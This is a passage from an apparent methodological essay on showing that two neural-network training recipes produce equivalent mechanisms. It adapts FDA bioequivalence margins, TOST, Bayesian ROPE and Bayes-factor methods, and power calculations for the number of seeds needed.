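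The multiple needs its own justification, because FDA's 0.893 combines a clinical limit of 125% with a regulatory constant of 0.25, and neither has any meaning for neural networks. A scaled margin can also be easy to meet when the reference recipe gives inconsistent results. Bali and colleagues, for example, found a layer whose heads varied noticeably between runs of the same recipe. A second recipe might differ from the first no more than runs of the first differ from each other, even though neither recipe produces a stable set of heads. The data would then support the claim that the recipe matters little, but they would not show a shared mechanism.

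A convention makes studies comparable and prevents a team from choosing a margin to suit its results. But the convention itself needs sound reasoning, and a margin that suits one measure may not suit another. Under an 80–125% margin, circuit scores of 0.90 and 0.73 would count as equivalent.

The choice of margin can determine whether the test supports equivalence. The table applies three margins to the invented circuit scores from the TOST example, using all five runs per recipe.

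| Basis of the margin | Limits | 90% interval | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences, if 0.05 is the smallest difference that matters in use | ±0.05 | −0.016 to 0.036 | Yes |
| Seed variation, at 0.893 times recipe A's standard deviation of 0.021 | ±0.019 | −0.016 to 0.036 | No |
| Convention, borrowed from drug regulation | 80% to 125% | 98.3% to 104.1% | Yes |

The second row treats recipe A's standard deviation as known, although five runs are too few to estimate it well. If the multiple were 2 instead of 0.893, the margin would be 0.042 and the same data would pass.

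Researchers should base the margin on the consequences of a difference wherever those are known, because none of the other bases explains why a larger difference would matter. Comparing the difference with seed variation is then a useful second test, much as drugs with a narrow therapeutic index must meet both fixed and scaled limits.

The plan should specify the margin, whatever its basis, along with the number of runs and the analysis. *Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them* (Zhang, 2026) describes companies that failed a test and then enrolled more volunteers, or added variables to the statistical model, to get a passing result. FDA accepted neither change. FDA also requires generic companies to submit their failed studies of the same formulation, and this rule would be just as useful for training runs.

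### Does scaling reward noisy measures?

A team can widen a scaled margin by measuring badly if the standard deviation includes measurement error. Suppose two recipes truly differ by 0.03 and the seed-to-seed standard deviation is 0.02. At FDA's multiple the margin is 0.018, so the recipes are not equivalent. If the team scores each run on too few prompts and adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the total standard deviation becomes √(0.02² + 0.04²), or about 0.045. The margin grows to 0.040, and the same recipes count as equivalent.

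Scaling also weakens TOST's usual penalty for noise, because the confidence interval and the margin widen together.

FDA limits the problem in several ways. The margin depends on the original drug's variability, so a company can't widen it by making a more variable generic. In the 2022 draft, FDA also tells companies to make sure that extreme values have not inflated the estimate of that variability. The limit on the estimated ratio applies however variable the drug is.

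Teams comparing recipes can copy these safeguards and can also separate measurement error from real variation between seeds. If a team scores each run twice, on separate sets of prompts, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the measurement variance. Subtracting this from the variance of single scores across runs gives an estimate of the seed-level variance, which should set the margin. A fixed cap on the margin gives further protection.

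If a measure doesn't respond to the mechanism, no choice of margin will make the test informative. A score that is pure noise has the same average for every recipe, so with enough runs it passes even a strict fixed margin. FDA faces this problem in trials that compare patients' outcomes instead of blood levels, and it recommends adding a placebo group. Both products must do significantly better than the placebo, which shows that the trial had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference. In a study of mechanisms, an untrained network or a model known to solve the task differently could take the placebo's place.

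### When ratios fail

Ratios suit AUC because clearance has a multiplicative effect on exposure. Most mechanism scores don't have this multiplicative structure, and many can be close to zero. If disabling some heads lowers accuracy by 0.2 points in one recipe and 0.3 points in another, the ratio is 67%, far outside the 80–125% range, although the difference of 0.1 points may be trivial. The logarithm is also undefined for scores that are zero or negative.

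Scores with a maximum of one cause the opposite problem. Suppose a circuit accounts for 98% of one model's behavior and 90% of another's. The ratio of the explained shares, 90 to 98, is 92%, which is well within the limits. The ratio of the unexplained shares, 10 to 2, is 500%, which is far outside them. The verdict based on a ratio therefore depends on which share the team reports, while the difference is 8 percentage points either way.

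The FDA uses differences when the outcome is a success rate. Differences are also a sensible default for mechanism scores between zero and one, with the margin in percentage points. A team that cares more about a drop from 98% to 90% than a drop from 58% to 50% could compare log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale near both ends. Log odds are undefined at zero and one, so perfect scores need care.

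### Equal averages with different spreads

Two recipes can have equivalent averages but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose every run of recipe A has a circuit score close to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Half of recipe B's runs score 1.00 and half score 0.80, which gives the same average and a standard deviation of 0.10. With enough runs, TOST would show that the averages are equivalent, even though no run of recipe B scores like a typical run of recipe A.

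The population criterion detects this. When the averages are equal, its value is (0.10² − 0.02²) / 0.02², or 24, while FDA's limit for laboratory tests is about 2.1. That limit does not apply to models, but the criterion can be expressed as a ratio of distances. Here, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a run of A and a run of B is 3.6 times the distance between two runs of A.

When a criterion combines averages and spreads in a single number, low variability can compensate for a wrong average. If the reference recipe has a standard deviation of 0.10, the new recipe has one of 0.02, and their averages are 0.09 apart, the criterion is −0.15, lower than the zero it gives for identical recipes. In 2001, the FDA guarded against this by also requiring the estimated ratio of averages to lie within 80–125%.

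Testing the average and the spread separately, as FDA does for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, is clearer, but spreads are hard to estimate from a few runs. With five runs per recipe and normally distributed scores, the upper end of the 90% interval for the ratio of standard deviations is 2.53 times the observed ratio. Even two recipes with identical observed spreads would narrowly fail FDA's limit of 2.5. In the circuit-score example, the observed ratio, B over A, is 1.05 and the upper end is 2.66, so those ten runs support similar averages but not similar spreads by this standard.

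The FDA does not let companies drop a volunteer's data merely because they are extreme, since that person may belong to a small group for whom the products really differ. Companies may exclude outliers only if records made at the time show a problem with the procedure. By the same standard, a team should keep a run in which the expected circuit never formed unless the training log shows a fault, such as the wrong dataset. Dropping the run would raise the recipe's average score and reduce the spread, making the recipe look more consistent than it is.

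## Bayesian ways to support sameness

A TOST p-value of 0.010 does not mean that two recipes have a 99% chance of being equivalent, because a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis. Bayesian analysis does give a probability of equivalence, but the analyst must first supply a *prior*, a probability distribution for the difference Δ that does not use the new data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a *posterior*:

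p(Δ | data) ∝ p(data | Δ) × p(Δ).

The first term on the right, the *likelihood*, measures how well each possible difference predicts the observed scores.

### The probability inside the ROPE

Bayesians call the range of negligible differences the *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE. It is the margin under another name, and it needs the same justification. The most direct measure of support for sameness is the share of the posterior that falls inside it:

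P(−δ < Δ < δ | data).

In the example with ten circuit scores, suppose the team uses a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, and the usual vague prior for the variance. The posterior is then a t distribution centered on the observed difference d, with the standard error as its scale. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, a tutorial on comparing machine-learning methods, show the same correspondence for a related test. The probability inside the ROPE is therefore one minus the p-values of the two one-sided tests:

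- Three seeds per recipe: 1 − 0.021 − 0.107 = 0.87
- Five seeds per recipe: 1 − 0.001 − 0.010 = 0.99

If the team claims equivalence only when this probability exceeds 0.95, its standard is slightly stricter than TOST at the 5% level, because the two p-values must sum to less than 0.05.

A probability also lets the team weigh the consequences of a mistake. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a wrong decision carries a loss of 20 units and making no decision carries a loss of 1. With three seeds, claiming equivalence has an expected loss of 0.13 × 20, or 2.6, so the team should wait. If the loss from a wrong decision were only 5 units, the expected loss would be about 0.64 and the team should make the claim.

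### Kruschke's rule

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a rule that compares an interval with the ROPE. A 95% *highest-density interval*, or HDI, contains 95% of the posterior probability, and every value inside it has a higher posterior density than any value outside. The rule has three outcomes:

- If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, accept that the difference is practically zero.
- If the whole HDI lies outside the ROPE, reject that.
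- If they partly overlap, withhold judgment.

Under the flat prior, the 95% HDI with three seeds runs from −0.046 to 0.079. This extends beyond the ROPE of ±0.05, so the team withholds judgment. With five seeds, the HDI runs from −0.022 to 0.042, which is inside the ROPE, so the team accepts equivalence. These HDIs are also the ordinary 95% confidence intervals, so the rule is equivalent here to TOST at the 2.5% level.

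The HDI+ROPE decision can change when the same parameter is expressed on a different scale. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, imagine a hamster that correctly judges whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47. Its owners treat any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing, so that range is the ROPE. The HDI for the success rate runs from 54.2% to 80.0%, entirely outside the ROPE, so they reject guessing. If they express the same posterior as odds, the HDI runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and overlaps the ROPE, which runs from 0.887 to 1.128, so they must withhold judgment.

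This happens because density is probability per unit of the scale, and a change of scale stretches some regions more than others. It could also happen with circuit scores near their maximum if one team reports them as percentages and another as log odds. Etz and colleagues recommend replacing the HDI with an interval that cuts off equal probability at each end, because its limits convert directly from one scale to another. The probability inside the ROPE also stays the same when the scale changes, provided the team converts the prior and the ROPE's limits along with the scores.

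### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For a point null, which states that the difference is exactly zero, it is

BF = p(data | Δ = 0) / ∫ p(data | Δ) π(Δ) dΔ,

where π is the prior for Δ under the alternative. The denominator averages the likelihood over every difference that the alternative allows. A factor of 10 means that the data were ten times as probable under the null.

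Exact equality is rarely plausible for two training recipes. Morey and Rouder (2011), in *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, developed versions for a null that covers a range. If one prior spans all differences, inside the margin and outside it, the factor is

BF = [P(inside | data) / P(outside | data)] / [P(inside) / P(outside)].

The Bayes factor for equivalence is the posterior odds of equivalence divided by the prior odds. The posterior odds come directly from the probability inside the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). This formula therefore links Bayes factors to the ROPE, although *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) notes that researchers have treated them as distinct procedures.

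Rearranging the formula separates evidence from belief:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The Bayes factor measures how far the data should move a reader's opinion, and the posterior is the opinion the reader should end up with. A large Bayes factor does not by itself mean that equivalence is probable. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of equivalence takes a reader who began with even odds to a probability of 91%, but it takes a reader who began with odds of 1 to 19 to only 34%.

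### How much the prior decides

The table shows a reanalysis of the ten scores with two priors for Δ. The narrow prior is uniform from −0.10 to 0.10. The wide prior is uniform from −1 to 1, the full range Δ can take when scores lie between zero and one. Both Bayes factors favor sameness.

| | Three seeds, narrow | Three seeds, wide | Five seeds, narrow | Five seeds, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability inside ±0.05 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
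| Bayes factor, point null | 2.4 | 24 | 4.2 | 42 |
| Bayes factor, interval null | 7.6 | 129 | 90 | about 1,700 |

The probability inside the ROPE hardly changes with the prior, but the Bayes factors change by a factor of 10 or more. With three seeds, widening the prior raises the interval Bayes factor from 7.6 to 129. Keeping the narrow prior and training two more runs per recipe raises it only to 90. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) states more generally that Bayes factors are highly sensitive to the prior, while Bayesian estimates typically are not.

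The wide prior puts 95% of its probability outside the margin, mostly on large differences such as 0.4 or 0.7. Even three noisy runs per recipe rule those out, so the hypothesis of a difference predicts the data poorly, and sameness looks better supported by comparison. The runs provide much less evidence about whether the difference is 0.04 or 0.06. With a point null, the effect has no limit, because doubling the width of an already wide prior roughly doubles the Bayes factor. A completely flat prior, though harmless for estimation, would make it infinite.

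The prior also affects how often a team makes false claims. Under the wide prior, an interval Bayes factor reaches 10 when the posterior probability is only 34%. If the true difference were exactly 0.05 and the noise were about as low as in the five-seed data, a team using a Bayes factor threshold of 10 would wrongly claim equivalence about 65% of the time under the wide prior and about 9% under the narrow one.

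### A dispute over which method works best

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, compared three procedures on simulated data for two groups: TOST at the 5% level, Kruschke's rule with a 95% HDI, and interval Bayes factors with thresholds of 3 and 10. TOST and Kruschke's rule had little ability to detect equivalence in small samples, while the Bayes factor detected it more often. They recommended that researchers rely more on the Bayes factor.

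The Bayes factor's extra power came with more false claims. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, a reply to the version published online that year, point to false-positive rates above 60% in the original simulation, at both thresholds, when the margin was 0.1 and the prior had its default width. That prior, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, puts only about 9% of its probability inside a margin of 0.1, so the Bayes factor reaches 3 when the posterior probability inside the margin is just 23%. Kruschke's rule with a 95% HDI errs toward caution, with a false-positive rate well below 5%.

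Campbell and Gustafson reran the study after adjusting each Bayesian threshold so that a true difference exactly at the margin would produce a false claim 5% of the time. They covered 51 true differences from 0 to 0.5, four sample sizes from 50 to 500 per group, three margins and three prior widths. They simulated 25,000 datasets for each of the 1,836 combinations. After calibration, the Bayes factor and Kruschke's rule had almost identical power, and the width of the prior no longer mattered.

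The thresholds needed for this were far from the conventional ones. Depending on the scenario, the Bayes factor threshold ranged from 4 to 196, and the HDI had to contain 34% to 94% of the posterior. For example, with 100 observations per group and a margin of 0.3, the calibrated procedures used a Bayes factor threshold of 58 and a 91% HDI.

TOST matched them in larger samples but had less power when samples or margins were small. An "optimal" frequentist test, which Campbell and Gustafson recommend for very small samples, matched them throughout. Like the unbiased test that Perlman and Wu criticized, it can declare equivalence however small the margin is relative to the noise, if the observed difference is close enough to zero. The same objection applies to the 34% HDI. An interval that holds only a third of the posterior can fit inside the margin while most of the posterior lies outside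 it, and few readers would call that support for sameness.

*Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, a 2024 reply to Campbell and Gustafson, argues that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. They normally apply typical thresholds without calibrating them, and the methods behave differently at those thresholds. That description of practice is fair, but it strengthens the case for checking the false-positive rate before relying on a default Bayes factor.

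Both simulations counted "undecided" and "different" as one outcome because TOST doesn't distinguish them. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, separated the two and found that interval Bayes factors were biased toward equivalence, because they were more often indecisive when the groups truly differed than when they were equivalent. Changing symmetrical thresholds could not remove this bias on its own. With the wide prior in the ten-score example, a Bayes factor of 10 for sameness needs a posterior probability of 34%, while a factor of 10 for a difference needs 99.5%, which shows how such a bias can arise. In *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, the same researchers suggest that Kruschke's rule, or its counterpart with confidence intervals, might be preferable because it lacks this bias.

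For training recipes, the posterior probability that the difference lies inside the region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is the better main result to report. A team that also reports a Bayes factor should show it under several priors. The smallest groups in the simulations had 50 observations, so it remains unclear how calibrated Bayes factors behave with three or five runs.

### The ROPE in machine learning

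Benavoli and colleagues used the ROPE to compare classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. They treated two classifiers as practically equivalent if their average accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, using ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. Each round splits a dataset into ten parts and, for each part, trains a model on the other nine and tests it on that part.

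This gave 540 comparisons. The ordinary test of no difference was not significant in 341 of them. In 74 of those 341, or 22%, the posterior probability of practical equivalence was above 0.95, and in the other 267 the data supported no conclusion. More than half of the 74 came from one pair, a decision-tree program and a variant of it. In six other comparisons, the difference was statistically significant but the classifiers were practically equivalent.

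The hundred results from each dataset are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the usual variance factor 1/n with

1/n + ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results. The data cannot reveal ρ, so they set it by a rule of thumb to the share of the data used for testing, here 0.1. The factor is then 0.121, so a hundred results are worth about eight independent ones. More rounds of cross-validation could never make them worth more than nine.

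The older habit has survived this proposal, as the "on par" claims that Knopov and Shvai criticized a decade later show.

### Borrowing information across tasks

A *hierarchical model* analyzes several tasks, datasets or recipes together. Each task j has its own difference Δ_j and seed-to-seed standard deviation σ_j, and the model treats these as draws from shared distributions that it estimates at the same time. Data from the other tasks can then help estimate Δ_j and σ_j for a task with few runs.

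The gain can be substantial for variances. With three seeds per recipe, one task gives four degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, while ten tasks with the same seed-level variance and independent scores give 40. If the standard error in the three-seed example stayed at 0.0226, the probability inside the ROPE would rise from 0.87 to about 0.92, because the team would know the noise level more precisely.

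Borrowing across tasks misleads when the tasks are less alike than the model assumes. Suppose nine tasks have a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.02 and the tenth has one of 0.06. A model with a single variance for all ten would estimate a standard deviation of about 0.027. For the tenth task, with three runs per recipe and a true difference of 0.05, a nominal 5% TOST based on that estimate would wrongly support equivalence about 13% of the time. Letting σ_j vary between tasks reduces the problem, but three runs provide little evidence of whether a task is unusually noisy.

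The noise may also be correlated across tasks. If a team scores the same six models on all ten tasks, one badly trained model can lower the scores on every task, so the tasks do not provide ten independent estimates of the variance.

Hierarchical models also pull the estimated differences toward each other. In the simplest case, with normal distributions and known variances, the estimate for task j is

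μ + [τ² / (τ² + SE_j²)] × (d_j − μ),

where μ is the average difference across tasks and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences. Benavoli and colleagues credit this pooling with more accurate estimates. They also cite earlier work by the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues, who argued that pooling makes claims of a difference more cautious. For claims of sameness it can do the opposite. Suppose μ is zero, τ is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.0226. An observed difference of 0.08 on one task then shrinks to 0.035, inside a margin of 0.05. If that task really does use a different circuit in the second recipe, the model has hidden the exception.

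Benavoli and colleagues limit this risk by drawing the true differences from a heavy-tailed distribution, which pulls outlying datasets less strongly toward the mean. Their model doesn't share information across datasets about variances, but this matters less with a hundred results per dataset than it would with three seeds.

The choice of statistical model can still change the conclusion. One study compared a classifier called AODE with a decision tree by estimating which outcome was most likely on a new dataset. A simpler analysis, which used only the average difference on each dataset, gave a probability of 0.91 that a win for AODE was the most likely outcome and 0.03 that practical equivalence was. The hierarchical model, which also used the variation within each dataset, put these probabilities at 0.46 and 0.51. A team that relies on pooling should therefore also report each task's unpooled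 estimate.

### What Bayesian analysis can do about few seeds

With one run per recipe, the data contain no information about seed-level variance, so the posterior for Δ under a flat prior does not exist. A prior on the variance makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. In the example, the first seeds scored 0.91 and 0.89. If the team assumes a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.02, the probability of a difference below 0.05 is 0.85. If it assumes 0.05, the probability is 0.50.

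Such a prior is legitimate if it comes from relevant data, such as 20 earlier runs of a similar recipe scored in the same way. TOST has no standard way to use that information. The team should show how the answer changes if the new recipe is noisier than the old one.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that the posterior does not depend on the analyst's plan for collecting data. A team that checks after three seeds and continues to five gets the same 0.99 as one that planned five from the start. But repeated checking still raises the rate of false claims, as it does with TOST, so readers who care about error rates need to know the stopping rule.

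The prior matters less as the amount of data grows. *A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* shows formally that if the true difference lies inside the ROPE, the posterior probability of the ROPE approaches 1 for almost any reasonable prior. For claims about recipes, the relevant sample size is the number of training runs, not the number of prompts.

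## How many training runs an equivalence claim needs

Machine learning teams commonly do two or three runs per recipe because runs are expensive. A team that does so without calculating whether that is enough may have almost no chance of showing equivalence, even if its recipes are identical. Knopov and Shvai give a method for calculating the required number of runs in advance.

Their work grew out of the inconclusive equivalence test described earlier, in which Knopov compared two ways of training an image classifier, with two runs of each. The score was the probability that a model rates an unfamiliar kind of image as more unusual than a familiar one, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. The two methods' scores differed by 0.0056, and the equivalence margin was 0.01.

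### Seed-level and item-level variance

Knopov and Shvai treat a run's observed score as the sum of three parts:

observed score = μ + a + e.

Here μ is the recipe's average over all seeds, a is the amount by which this run's true score differs from μ, and e is the error from testing the run on a limited number of items. The variance of a is the *seed-level variance*, σ². The variance of e is the *item-level variance*, v. If each run has its own fresh sample of test items, the variance of a single observed score is

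τ² = σ² + v,

and the variance of the difference between two recipes with n runs each is 2τ²/n.

More test items reduce v but leave σ² unchanged. For a model with accuracy p on m items, v is p(1 − p)/m. Suppose accuracy is 90% and the seed-level standard deviation σ is 2 percentage points. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation of a run's score is 2.2 points. With 10,000 items, it is 2.0 points, and adding more items cannot bring it below σ. More runs reduce the contributions of both variances, because the variance of the mean score over n runs is (σ² + v)/n.

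Variation between seeds can be larger than the benchmark's sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project whose 1,000-item benchmark implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Scores varied about twice as much when the researchers repeated one recipe with new seeds. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed.

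Each run also has to repeat every random stage that the claim covers. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 pretrained BERT models five times. In Knopov and Shvai's analysis of those runs, the pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two language tasks and 13% on a third, and most of the rest came from fine-tuning. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated training with 200 seeds for each source of randomness. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as drawing a new sample of training data. A team that changes only the initial weights can therefore underestimate how much models trained with the same recipe differ.

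### When all runs share one test set

Teams usually score every run on the same items. A hard item then lowers every run's score, and much of its effect cancels when the team subtracts one recipe's average from the other's. The relevant τ² is the variance between runs on that test set. The sample variance s² estimates it directly, so the team should not add a separate term for item-level variance.

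Including item-level variance in the calculation can increase the number of training runs needed. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, all 25 BERT models correctly classified the same 82% of the items, so their accuracies differed less than independent errors would imply. Knopov and Shvai calculate that five runs per recipe are enough for an equivalence margin of one percentage point. Adding the item-level variance would raise this to 20.

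Testing every run on the same prompts also narrows the claim. If some prompts favor one recipe, more runs will not average out the advantage, and the variance between runs will not reveal it. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, resampling them shows how much the result depends on the sample. But resampling prompts that all follow the pattern "gave a drink to" cannot show whether the result holds for other patterns.

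*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares game-playing agents with and without memory on 64 test maps. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for those maps, but 178 for the broader claim, which must also allow for the choice of maps. No number of seeds is enough to estimate one agent's own success rate that precisely for the broader claim, because uncertainty from the maps alone exceeds 5 points.

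Some of the variation in accuracy between runs may also disappear on a larger test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on the whole population of such images. Each run got a somewhat different set of images wrong, and the runs that did best on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half.

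That result depends on stable training and on test images that resemble the training images. When Jordan fine-tuned a large BERT model 1,000 times, the standard deviation between runs was 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 points for the population. Variation was several times larger on images unlike those used in training. Mechanism scores could differ between runs because the runs really differ or because of the particular prompts used. A team can find out which by scoring each run on two separate sets of prompts. If runs that score high on one set also score high on the other, the differences between runs are real, and only more runs will average them out.

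### The power function and the run count

TOST at the 5% level supports equivalence when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If the standard error SE is known, this happens when the observed difference d lies between

−δ + z₁·SE and δ − z₁·SE,

where z₁ is 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. If d is normally distributed around the true difference Δ, the probability of landing in that range is

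power = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − z₁) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − z₁) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A negative result counts as zero, because the interval is then too wide to fit inside the margin.

When the recipes are truly equal, Δ is zero and the power is 2Φ(δ/SE − z₁) − 1. Setting this to at least a target π gives

δ/SE ≥ z₁ + z₂,

where z₂ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability (1 + π)/2. The target is split in this way because d can miss the range on either side. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282. Substituting SE = √(2τ²/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

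n ≥ 2τ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

The four runs in Knopov's comparison had a pooled standard deviation of about 0.008. With a margin of 0.01, the formula gives

2 × 0.008² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.01² = 10.96,

or 11 runs per method. Replacing the normal values with those of the t distribution allows for uncertainty about the noise and raises the answer to 12. In a simulation with 12 runs, TOST supported equivalence 81% of the time.

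With two runs, the 90% interval would typically extend 0.023 on each side of the estimate, more than twice the margin. The test could succeed only if the runs happened to agree so closely that the team underestimated the noise. In simulations calibrated to Knopov's data, the test succeeded about 3% of the time when the methods were truly equal, so the team was almost certain to fail to show equivalence.

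An equivalence claim needs the fewest runs when the two methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs per method would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% would take about 42 runs per method. The number of runs needed also rises steeply as the margin δ shrinks, because it is inversely proportional to δ². The table gives Knopov and Shvai's counts for the same noise and no true difference between the methods.

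| Margin | Runs per method, 80% power | Runs per method, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.015 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 4, raised to 5 | 5 |

For the invented circuit scores, the pooled variance is 0.000475. Five runs per recipe would give about 88% power at the margin of 0.05 if the recipes were truly equal. A margin of 0.03 would require ten runs per recipe.

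Showing that two recipes differ by less than δ takes slightly more training runs than detecting a difference of δ. At 80% power, the standard formula for detecting a difference at the 5% level has the same form but uses (1.960 + 0.842)² in place of (1.645 + 1.282)², so it requires about 8% fewer runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, puts the number of seeds needed to detect a 2-point gain at about 99 per recipe. That figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 107 seeds per recipe.

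Some published power formulas can overstate power. Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014), in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*, examined an approximation that, when the true difference is nonzero, ignores the chance of missing the equivalence range on the side farther from that difference. In one drug study with 50 volunteers and a very small true difference, it gave a power of 80.4% when the exact value was 71.6%. Knopov and Shvai's formula accounts for misses on both sides, and the power from its t version never exceeds the exact power of the standard equal-variance test for any true difference within the margin.

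### Checks on real training runs

The formula assumes roughly normal scores, so Knopov and Shvai also tested it on two public collections of models. One contains 1,000 runs of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. The other contains the 25 BERT models from Sellam and colleagues. The table shows how many runs per recipe would give 80% power at a margin of one percentage point if two recipes were truly equal.

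| Task | Runs available | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs needed per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifying photographs | 1,000 | 1.36 | 33 |
| SST-2, judging film reviews | 25 | 0.49 | 5 |
| MNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 25 | 0.21 | 3, raised to 5 |
| RTE, a smaller and harder test of the same kind | 25 | 6.09 | 636 |

The three language tasks use the same pretrained models, but the largest standard deviation is almost 30 times the smallest. Fine-tuning is unstable on RTE, where even an equivalence margin of 5 points would require 27 runs per recipe. The number of runs needed for one task or mechanism score may therefore be far too small for another.

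Knopov and Shvai had 1,000 runs of a single recipe, so they could measure power directly. They repeatedly drew two groups at random, so the true difference was zero, and applied TOST. At a margin of 1.73 points, for which the formula gives 12 runs per group, the test supported equivalence 79% of the time, close to the predicted 83%. When they shifted one group by exactly the margin, the false-positive rate never exceeded 5.5%. These results are reassuring because the scores were far from normally distributed, with a long tail of badly trained runs.

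They also compared pairs of recipes that really differed. For small image classifiers, changing the optimizer or the activation function had little effect on average accuracy, and ten runs per recipe supported equivalence within one point in both cases. When they reanalyzed every possible choice of two seeds from those ten, only 2% to 4% of the choices supported the same conclusion. With three seeds, 3% to 7% did.

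### Why five runs is the minimum

Knopov and Shvai do not rely on the formula below five runs per recipe, so they raise any smaller answer to five. The formula treats the standard error as known, but an estimate from two or three runs varies widely from one experiment to the next. In their simulations with two runs, the formula gave a power of about zero in cases where the true power was as high as 18%. With three runs, its power estimate could be 17 percentage points too low or 5 too high.

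A positive TOST result with two runs is weak evidence, even though the test's false-positive rate is still about 5% or less if scores are normal. For noise like that in Knopov's data, the equal-variance version gives a positive result 5.4% of the time if the true difference is zero and 4.4% of the time if it is 0.0056, so a positive result does little to distinguish the two cases.

Rare failures are a greater danger, because a few runs will often miss them. Suppose every run of recipe A has a circuit score near 0.90. Recipe B does the same in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% the circuit does not form and the score is 0.10. The averages differ by 0.04, so the recipes are not equivalent at a margin of 0.03. But five runs of B will include no failure 77% of the time, and a team with such a sample would probably claim equivalence. The five-run minimum does not prevent this error, and the problem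 is hard to see under the formula's assumptions. The team has to estimate the failure rate separately, which takes many more runs.

### Estimating the noise with a pilot

The formula requires a value for τ², but two runs per recipe are too few to estimate it well. The standard deviations in Knopov's data were 0.0035 for one method and 0.0107 for the other, each based on a single pair of runs. Although the second variance was more than nine times the first, the difference was not statistically significant. With uncertainty in the pooled variance included, the 95% range for the required number of runs was 4 to 3,542. Even under the more favorable assumption that both methods had the same true variance, the range was 4 to about 430.

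A *pilot* is a small preliminary experiment that estimates the noise. With five runs per recipe and normally distributed scores, the 95% range for the required number of runs narrows to between half and 3.7 times the estimate. The team then does the prescribed number of new training runs and excludes the pilot from the final test. Reusing the pilot runs would make the sample size depend on some of the test data, and the usual guarantee on the error rate might not hold.

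Pilot runs tend to give too low an estimate of how many runs are needed. Knopov and Shvai simulated the whole procedure with the 1,000 image classifiers, aiming for 80% power. The procedure achieved 66% power at a margin of 1.73 points and 60% at a margin of one point, because two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small. A pilot's sample variance is more often below the true variance than above it, because a few very high estimates balance many slightly low ones. A pilot of ten runs also has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds, which contribute much of the variance.

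The remedy is to replace the estimated variance in the formula with its upper 80% confidence bound, which exceeds the true variance in 80% of pilots if scores are normal. For a pilot of five runs per recipe, the bound is 1.74 times the estimate. At the wider margin, using the bound raised the achieved power to 80% and the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50. At the narrower margin, it raised the power to 78% and the average number of runs from 77 to 121.

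When a pilot is too expensive, a team can estimate seed variance from other models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, which the team could score with its own circuit measure. Because pretraining is costly, *ReScraper* (2026) takes a common shortcut and estimates seed variance from five runs at 400 million parameters, the smallest size in the study. Applying such an estimate to a larger model assumes that the noise does not grow with size. The estimate should at least come from the same score on the same task, because the noise varied so much between SST-2 and RTE.

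### Intervals that ignore the seeds

Many papers calculate intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and records how much the result changes. If the bootstrap resamples only test items and keeps the trained models fixed, the interval describes those particular models, not the recipes used to train them. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a paired bootstrap of this kind in which two models with the same configuration but different seeds differed significantly.

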